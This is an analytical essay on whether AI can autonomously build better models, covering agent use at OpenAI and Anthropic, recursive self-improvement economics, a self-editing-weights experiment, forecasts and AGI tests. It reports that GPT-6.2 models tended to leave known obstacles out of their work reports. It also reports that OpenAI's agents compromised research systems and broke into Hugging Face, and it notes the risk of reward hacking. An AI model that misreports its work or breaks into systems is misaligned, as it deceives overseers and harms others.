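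The claim is plausible because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, and a human intern who needs correcting on most day-long jobs is still an intern. It seems generous given the success rates, since agents working alone still failed most tasks of four to eight hours in October, and a task of a few days is several times longer. The claim is also only about a helper, while the proposed test requires a system that can work without human help.

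OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output. eWeek more accurately treats it as the amount of work researchers hand over.

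The later figures have the same limitation. In October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

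OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that agents are extremely useful to researchers, though not that agents could run a project without them.

In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The question closely resembles a safety threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defined "High" capability in AI self-improvement as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

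The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet the High threshold. By OpenAI's standards, this makes it a strong assistant, though not an independent researcher. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so a supervisor cannot safely rely on the agent's own account.

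### Who had the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. Models had helped implement those ideas.

Their answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

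This is better evidence about real model development than a benchmark can give, but it consists of people's recollections of their own work. Researchers may remember their own contributions more clearly than the agent's, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea that emerged from a long conversation. People also chose which ideas to test. If they gave their own ideas more trials, more of those ideas would have reached the finished model even if the agent's had been equally good.

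The two examples from GPT-6.2 Astra are also modest. In both, a researcher guided the conversation and could recognise a good suggestion. An agent working alone would have to pick out that suggestion from its bad ones. Agents had no such partner in InnovationEval, and neither of the two that had to invent a method came close to the human method.

Some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling it up. Staff generally thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions, though one pretraining researcher doubted this would last long.

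### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic reported in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The index grades work by level of autonomy and counts Claude as leading when it reaches level 4. Infobae explains that at this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At lower levels, a person has to do or direct more of the work. Anthropic found no task in its measurements that ran fully autonomously, without a supervisor, so the 26% is not the share of research that would continue without staff.

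The index can rise faster than ability does. If many tasks are just below level 4, a small improvement in Claude can move them all to level 4 at about the same time. The index would then rise sharply, even though people would be doing only slightly less of the work on each task.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that always overrated Claude by the same amount would inflate the level of the index, but would be less likely to produce the whole increase since February. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal work, mainly to see whether AI was speeding it up. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version of METR's report omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. Naam criticises Anthropic for these redactions and for publishing less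 detailed data than OpenAI.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Merged code is code that staff have accepted into the company's shared software.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about who builds the models. A researcher can spend a week deciding what to test and then have Claude write the program in ten minutes. Claude would get credit for every line, and the figure would not include the researcher's week. Agents can also write a long program where a person would have written a short one, or produce tools that nobody would have written by hand. The extra code raises Claude's share without replacing any human work.

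Agents can write a much larger share of the code than the share of research and development they lead. Anthropic reports that Claude led only 26% of its research and development three months after writing over 80% of its merged code. The gap was probably wider at Mirendil, where agents wrote more than 99% of the code for a new model but one researcher chose the approaches and judged the results. OpenAI similarly says that the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

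Code still matters to the proposed test, because a builder that could not write it would fail immediately. Judging by the figure, though, writing code no longer seems to be the main obstacle in these companies. As agents take over coding, researchers spend more of their time on the jobs agents do badly, and those jobs increasingly determine how fast a project can go.

### Steps that people still perform

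People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a tiny share. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because a plan uses far less text than a program, and even a decision to begin a $500 million training run might fit in one sentence.

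In the early steps of the test, agents write and repair much of the software, but people supply most of the central ideas for the model. OpenAI's staff still trust their own judgement of data quality over the agents'. During pretraining, agents can monitor a run and answer questions about it, but people decide which run gets the compute and often have to help launch it.

People remain more important in post-training, where they came up with all the central ideas that OpenAI's researchers named and where agents usually fail to build a working practice environment without help. Human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers. Some of that growth followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The increase suggests that the company has not yet found a way to leave decisions about a model's behaviour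 to other models.

People also stop the work when something goes wrong. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but the total hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models.

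Even on the loosest reading of "autonomously", the system itself must choose among ideas and decide which results justify a larger run. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not count as a pass, no matter how much of its code Codex wrote.

People may control a step even if agents could do it. Agents at OpenAI have tried to write inference code and usually failed, which shows a limit on what they can do. The decision to start a large run is different, because OpenAI wants even its future automated researcher to work under human supervision. As long as people make that decision, the company's records cannot show how well an agent would make it.

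## Repeated improvement and forecasts of its arrival

A system that passed the proposed test would have built one better model. Recursive self-improvement would require that model to build a better one in turn, and so on. The first success would not guarantee the next, because the new model could outperform competing models at science and coding but be no better than its builder at building models.

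Many people use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that for years developers have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. According to a July note from METR, some people count any such feedback as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous growth or for growth that keeps accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful middle position, in which the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement.

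Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research does not meet that standard, because the share does not show how much better each new model is at research. A-Evolve-Training did not complete a loop either, because the model it improved never did the improving itself.

### Gains that shrink, hold steady or grow

Suppose each model builds the next one, and the first successor scores 10 points higher than its builder on some index of ability. Later progress depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

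| Each gain is | First five gains | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the last one | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 19 | 20 |
| Equal to the last one | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 times the last one | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8, 50.6 | 132 | 1,133 |

In the first case, the total never passes 20, however many models follow. All three cases are recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, but only the third fits the usual picture of runaway AI. The length of each round also matters. If each took two years, the third series would take two decades to reach its last figure.

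That length has a minimum because training runs take time. A developer might spend seven months on research and five on the final training run, about the time a run of Grok 4's size would take on 100,000 chips. If AI did all the research instantly, the cycle would shrink from twelve months to five, a speed-up of 2.4 times. Any further speed-up would require a shorter final run. The true limit on the speed-up is probably lower, because much of the research time is spent waiting for smaller runs to finish.

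Compute is a related limit. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million AI researchers would still have the same chips, so each could run a thousandth as many experiments. Better judgement could make up for some of this. But with a fixed supply of chips, the AI researchers might never find, or be able to use, methods that help only in large models.

Ideas also get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that companies in industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, which looks like fast progress, but the remaining apples are higher up. If each model builds the next, each would have to find harder improvements than the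 last to keep the gains steady.

A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expects such growth spurts because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training. If agents make one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before until somebody improved the other one. Agents are likely to help most with tasks whose results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with tasks that need a long training run to check, such as choosing an architecture.

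### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, also tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year. The team assumes that research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI agents, has also tripled every year. The return to research is therefore about 1, meaning that 1% more effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency.

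For the last quantity, the team compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, on the assumption that better methods help as much as more compute does. The team had almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, so it worked out how large that would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

If one extra ECI point made research 15% more productive, efficiency would rise by 15% and the index by 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point. Each point would then produce about one more, as in the middle row of the table above. A productivity gain above 15% would match the bottom row.

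To estimate how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

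At 9%, an extra point leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5. The feedback already more than doubles the effect of an outside improvement, but the successive gains shrink toward zero. The team concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

The 9% is probably too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and research also depends on chips, which a better model does not supply. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

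The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in, which pays for more chips. In their July note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose". The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

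Anthropic reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI building AI has already sped progress up. Both claims can be true, because a 50% speed-up, for example, is less than a doubling. Neither establishes whether the feedback sustains itself. A tool could double the pace once and then add nothing more, and a runaway feedback loop could begin with a speed-up too small to notice.

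### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Duan and colleagues dated 10 September 2026, ranks AI systems on five levels by how much of their own improvement they direct. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people still lead development at the lower levels. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots, the scale runs from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement. At the levels in between, a system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.

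Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that current experiments point towards the top of this scale. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* reports his argument that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades, for example in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He argues that it is far harder to create an AI that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

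Bentley is right that feedback alone proves little. A chess program that learns by playing itself gets better at chess, but not at designing chess programs. However, his list includes more than the proposed test requires, such as a system making its own chips. Agents also already do some of what he describes, including writing training code and running experiments with it.

The levels are also weak evidence of whether a system can build a model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own loop on the first three levels, although that loop improves a robot's stored skills without changing the underlying AI model. A system could therefore be halfway up the scale without having trained anything. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of reward hacking. Reward hacking is worse in a loop than in a single project, because a model that only seems better would then build the next one.

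### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B edit its own weights directly. The model could see its graded answers on mathematics practice problems, write programs that changed the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the original with the edited version. The team blocked ordinary training, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning. Before each submission, the software tested the edit on reserved problems, and the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it.

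The model withdrew in five of eight sessions. Its edits in the other three raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant.

The best edit simply raised one setting by the same amount in 48 of the model's layers, after which fewer answers reached the length limit. The original model sometimes found the right result and then repeated itself until it hit that limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. Much of the gain therefore probably came from letting the model finish answers it could already work out.

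The gains did not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The model that scored 63.8% therefore contains only the last edit. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the edits, because the software compared each one with the original model rather than with the edit already in use. If the same three edits had been submitted in reverse, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then fallen to 57.8%. Accuracy rises with every edit in only one of the six possible orders.

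In a real loop, the edited model would run the next session on itself, which the team leaves for future work. The gains might add up, but once the model had stopped repeating itself, it would have to find a different fault to fix, and most faults are probably harder to fix by changing one setting. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement, and this experiment is so far bounded self-refinement.

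Larger models seem to be better at editing their own weights. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion versions broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. But this comparison covers very few sessions and only one family of models. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November.

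The same report describes a larger gain from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This is useful, but the small model cannot improve Astra in turn, so the improvement does not repeat.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts about AI building AI often sound alike but describe different events.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Is it the proposed test? |
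|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, a target repeated in September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Only in part |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 | Nearly |
| Experts surveyed by METR, published August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 | No, it concerns pace |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 | No, it is far broader |

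Clark's forecast is the closest to the proposed test. He means a successor built with no human involvement, which is stricter than the loose reading of "autonomously". His event is easier in another way, because the successor would not have to beat the best model of any kind unless its builder was already the leader. He also forecasts only that a system will be able to build a successor, and a company might have such a system without ever letting it try.

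OpenAI's date is a goal with no probability attached. Reaching it would not show that a system could pass the test, since one human researcher usually can't build a leading model alone either. If OpenAI defines "researcher" as generously as it defined "research intern", it could meet the goal without such a system.

Both OpenAI and Clark's company, Anthropic, benefit when people believe their systems will soon be this capable. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain says that anyone with a firm timetable "strikes me as deluded or selling something". He also says that some of the boldest predictions from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

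The METR survey asked about effective compute, which combines the chips used for training with the efficiency of the methods. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave the acceleration an 8% chance. This is the closest of the four to a forecast of a working loop, but companies could also cause the acceleration by buying chips faster. The survey also came before nearly all the agent results described so far.

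Other estimates concern what would happen after AI takes over the research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with researchers that suggest progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in ability. Someone who put the chance at 5% might also have agreed, since the claim was only that it could happen.

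The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Their median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median is later. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert underestimates progress.

Clark's date and the panel's are more than twenty years apart, but both could be right. AI might build its own successor in 2028 and still do worse than good lawyers or managers for decades, if the loop stalled or improved only the skills needed for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because research on algorithms offers quick, checkable results, unlike most other work. Anyone who expects the loop to improve every ability quickly has to reject one of the two dates.

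## What the test can show about AGI

The main argument for the test is that building a better foundation model is a long and varied task, and nobody can write down in advance the steps that will beat a rival. The result is also hard to fake for long. A builder can inflate a model's benchmark scores, but people who use the model for their own work will notice if it is worse than its competitors. Unlike an AI system that writes a great novel, one that builds better foundation models without help could also make human AI researchers unnecessary.

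A commenter on *The Crux List*, a forum post that collects points of disagreement about AI risk, proposed defining AGI by that consequence. On this view, a system is AGI once it is capable of "open-ended development", meaning that it needs no more human research and can reach any level of ability in any field, given only time and a maintained data centre. The commenter wrote that GPT-4 fell short because no amount of time would improve it without further human research.

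Another commenter replied that speed matters too, and imagined a system that improves by trying random changes. The example borrows the Elo scale from chess to measure how well someone chooses actions in general, so that a person with a 200-point advantage makes the better choice 76% of the time. The system starts 1,000 points below the average person. Its first gain of 100 points takes a week, and each further gain takes five times as long as the last. To catch up with the average person, it needs ten gains:

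1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁹ = 2,441,406 weeks

That is about 47,000 years. The system fits the definition, but nobody needs to worry about it. The first commenter accepted the point and admitted that natural selection would also count as AGI. He or she then added a requirement that the system should be able to discover, within a few years, the theoretical science that people would reach by the year 3000 without AI or supercomputers.

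Nobody could check whether a system had met that deadline. The proposed test implies a more practical one, at least if "state of the art" means the best model of any kind. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so if a builder needed decades, rivals would have overtaken its model long before it was finished. The test requires only one better model, so in that respect it is easier than the commenter's definition, which requires improvement that never runs out.

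### Would an AGI have to pass?

Anyone who says that the question of AGI isn't worth taking seriously until a system passes the test must believe that an AGI, or something close to it, would pass. The obvious objection is that people are generally intelligent, yet almost none of them could pass, since building a foundation model usually takes a large team (Olmo 3 had 67 authors).

The best reply is that AGI would be software and a company could run thousands of copies, so the fair comparison is with a team. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that groups of AGIs should not need help from people, because groups of people have built companies and gone to the moon without help from any other intelligent beings. The reply is mostly sound, but a good team is valuable partly because its members think differently, and copies of one model may all miss the same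 thing. The agents on alphaXiv showed this weakness when they could see one another's scores and crowded around an early leading approach.

An AGI might also fail the test because it lacks training rather than ability. Most well-educated adults know nothing about learning rates, and neither would a system that matched them exactly. However, many of those adults could learn the job in a few years. An AGI should be able to do the same from textbooks and practice runs, so a fair test would allow time for study. If a system still failed after that, it would be evidence against general intelligence, because learning an unfamiliar job is a large part of what people mean by the term.

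The requirement to beat the best model of any kind is harder to defend. Several companies employ excellent researchers, but only one company can lead at any moment. If five equally good teams had equal budgets and luck decided which was ahead, each would lead a fifth of the time, so an AGI exactly as good as one of them would fail four times out of five. The only good answer is to relax the requirement and ask whether the system can match a strong human team on the same budget. This would also answer most of the compute objection discussed earlier, since the organisers could run the contest at a size they can afford.

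### Could a narrower system pass?

The proposal does not claim that a system that passes the test is AGI. Many people would probably treat it as AGI anyway, so it matters whether a system could build an excellent model and still be bad at most other things.

Building models suits current AI unusually well because progress can be measured by prediction error, a small trial takes minutes, and all the work happens on a computer. The work of a head teacher or a diplomat has no comparable score. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, a forum post, one participant says that current systems seem more impressive to people who use them for coding, and that their competence drops steeply elsewhere. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another forum essay, makes the general point that even a calculator would look superintelligent on the wrong benchmark.

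A builder may also need less insight than the test's supporters assume. Evolution produced human minds without any understanding of how they work. An agent with only patience and engineering competence might build a better model by scaling up and refining known designs. Opus 5.5 won the pretraining task in Singularity-Bench in roughly this way, though on a tiny budget.

A supporter of the test can answer that the builder's own gaps don't matter much, because it could train a successor without them. A system that is hopeless at negotiation might still build a model that is good at it. This is plausible for any skill that the builder can practise at little expense and score automatically. Negotiation is harder because a model learns it from dealing with people, who answer at human speed and may refuse to take part, and it sometimes takes years to find out whether a deal was good. Passing the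 test would therefore be strong evidence that AI can soon become excellent at mathematics and programming without human researchers, but weaker evidence that it can do so in other kinds of human work.

### What a result is worth as evidence

If passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, a pass can still be evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong it is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, say within five years. They also think there is a 90% chance that some system would pass the test if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it isn't.

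Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit these beliefs. AGI is near in 100 of them, and a system passes in 90 of those. AGI is not near in the other 900, but a system still passes in 270. There are then 360 worlds with a pass, and AGI is near in 90 of them:

90 / (90 + 270) = 25%

The systems fail in the remaining 640 worlds, and AGI is near in ten of those, or about 1.6%. On these numbers, a pass makes it two and a half times as likely that AGI is near, though still improbable, and a failure makes it much less likely.

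A failure is much weaker evidence against AGI being near if an AGI would often fail for lack of compute. If a system would pass only half the time when AGI is near, a failure occurs in 50 of the 100 worlds where AGI is near and in 630 of the others, so the probability that AGI is near is about 7% after a failure. The table gives this case and two more, all starting from 10%.

| Assumption | AGI is near, given a pass | AGI is near, given no pass |
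|---|---|---|
| 90% pass if AGI is near, 30% if not | 25% | 1.6% |
| 50% pass if AGI is near, 30% if not | 16% | 7% |
| 90% pass if AGI is near, 5% if not | 67% | 1.2% |
| As in the first row, but there is only a 20% chance that anyone runs the test | 25% | 9% |

The third row shows that a pass is convincing if a narrower system would rarely succeed. The disagreement over whether a pass is sufficient to show AGI is about how often a narrower system would succeed. Organisers could make such success rarer by adding tasks with no clear score, such as deciding how the new model should treat a user in distress and defending the decision to critics.

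The last row is closest to the present situation. Nobody has given an agent the budget to build a leading model and let it work without human help, so the lack of a pass is very little evidence about whether AGI exists.

The starting probability also matters a great deal. Under the first row's assumptions, a pass would move someone who began at 1% to about 3%, and someone who began at 50% to 75%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would still disagree about whether AGI was close.

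Even after a clear failure, the probability of AGI is still 1.6%, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Whether AGI is worth taking seriously depends on both its probability and how much is at stake, but the proposal leaves out the stakes.

### Late warnings and false alarms

A pass might come too late to be a useful warning. Laws, safety research and international agreements take years. If everyone waited for a pass before taking AGI seriously, they would start preparing only after an AI system could build its own successor.

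How much time would then remain depends on how AGI arrives. Byrnes expects almost none. He thinks AGI will come from a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's than to today's language models. He guesses that once such a system looks at all impressive, making it superintelligent will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which 30 people could in principle do in a year. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be about enough hardware to train a human-level system. If he is right, language-model agents could keep failing the proposed test until shortly before superintelligence arrived, because their failures would not be evidence about the new algorithm.

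Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and people have used that same design to invent farming, science and rockets. This is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but weaker evidence that the last stage of research will be short. Byrnes points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, but the chimpanzee brain was already the product of a very long search, and researchers might get stuck before they reach an equivalent point. He also says he believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but he does not defend this belief in the post and allows that he could be wrong.

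A failure can mislead even if AGI comes from language models. *The Crux List* asks how much better existing models could become through new harnesses and fine-tuning alone. A model might fail the test in January and pass in June with the same weights because someone had written better software around it. The post also asks whether the people involved would notice that a system had become capable of AGI, and whether a lack of warning signs would be strong evidence that there was little to warn about. In the Bayes example, a lack of signs would be strong evidence only if somebody had looked hard for them.

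Taking AGI seriously too early also does harm. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, says that talk of imminent AGI misleads high-school students, who avoid some fields because they think studying them is pointless, and chief executives, who choose projects based on overestimates of what AI will soon be able to do. He also worries about an investment bubble. Earlier waves of excitement about AI ended in "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed. He would therefore welcome a public test that every system failed.

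These harms are real, but they don't justify waiting until an AI system passes the test before doing anything. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $100 billion of harm if AGI arrived soon. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving soon is above 1%, which it still is after the failure in the first row of the table. A student deciding whether to give up on medicine should want much stronger evidence, because the loss is certain and hard to undo. So it makes little sense for everybody to use the same threshold for taking AGI seriously.

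Weaker versions of the test are more useful as warnings. Beating a human recipe on a small budget, which agents have done for single stages, could justify modest steps such as closer monitoring of how much of their research AI companies hand over to agents. Beating human teams on a $1 million budget could justify stronger measures. Preparations would then begin well before a system beat the best model of any kind, and Ng's students would have no reason to change their plans at the first warning.

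### Other yardsticks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities instead of achievements. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper gives ten of them equal weight. A system that can do all the tasks that test these abilities scores 100% and counts as AGI.

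| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual rows are more informative than the total. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories, but it would be unable to learn a new job. The scores are also old. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

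This definition and the proposed test can give different results for the same system. Ten of the points are for hearing, including a sense of rhythm, and training a model doesn't require either, so a system could build a leading model and still score well below 100%. The definition is also deliberately limited to what well-educated individuals can do and excludes specialised job skills, so a system could score 100% but know too little engineering to build a model.

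Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately so that a system cannot hide a weakness by solving the task in another way, whereas the proposed test allows workarounds. For example, an agent that forgets everything between sessions can keep a log and read it in the next session, as the agents in AutoTrainess did. The log is a good solution for someone who wants to know what AI will soon be able to do, but it covers up a weakness that matters when asking whether AI has a mind like a person's.

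Ng's own proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, comes closer to hiring a remote worker. An AI system and a skilled professional each get a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, have them take calls, and give feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

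Secrecy is the main advantage because developers tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. Any fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of intelligence. Ng also wants to avoid the weakness of Alan Turing's original test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. When the Loebner Prize competition ran that test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

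But one job is too few. A system that could do 90% of jobs would pass a single randomly chosen trial 90% of the time. It would pass 20 in a row only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so a judge needs dozens of varied jobs to tell a general system from one that is only good at most office work. Even then, a few days per job would not show whether the system could keep a project going for months. The proposed test does show this, so the two tests would complement each other.

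Byrnes suggests a far more demanding test, in which a system must write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He argues that current systems are not AGI because none could do this. Founding a company is more varied than training a model, and success depends on customers, who are harder to game than a benchmark. But most companies started by capable people never come close to $1 billion, and a system without legal rights could not sign a lease. A success would be very convincing evidence of AGI, but an AGI would probably fail most of the time, so one failure would be almost no evidence that a system is not AGI.

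A cheaper test is to remove everything about one scientific field from a model's training data, give the model the problems that led people to create the field, and see whether it reinvents the field. InnovationEval does this on a small scale, with one training method instead of a whole field. As in Byrnes's example, failure is only weak evidence against AGI, because most scientists have never founded a field either.

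### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the launch, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

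Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he neither defined AGI nor gave further evidence. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train these models, so his opinion alone should not count for much.

The best evidence for Brockman's view is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester. However, it got that score with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, which deletes the reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7%.

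The 99.9% figure is more relevant to what Astra can do when someone uses it properly. The lower figure, which critics usually treat as the true one, comes from a test that wipes Astra's memory of its recent reasoning, a condition no human player faces when learning a new game. That figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they all took the test under the same condition. The 37-point gap also shows how much a harness can change a result without any change to the model.

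Even a perfect score would not prove AGI, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said when the benchmark launched. After Astra's result, the foundation repeated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most jobs.

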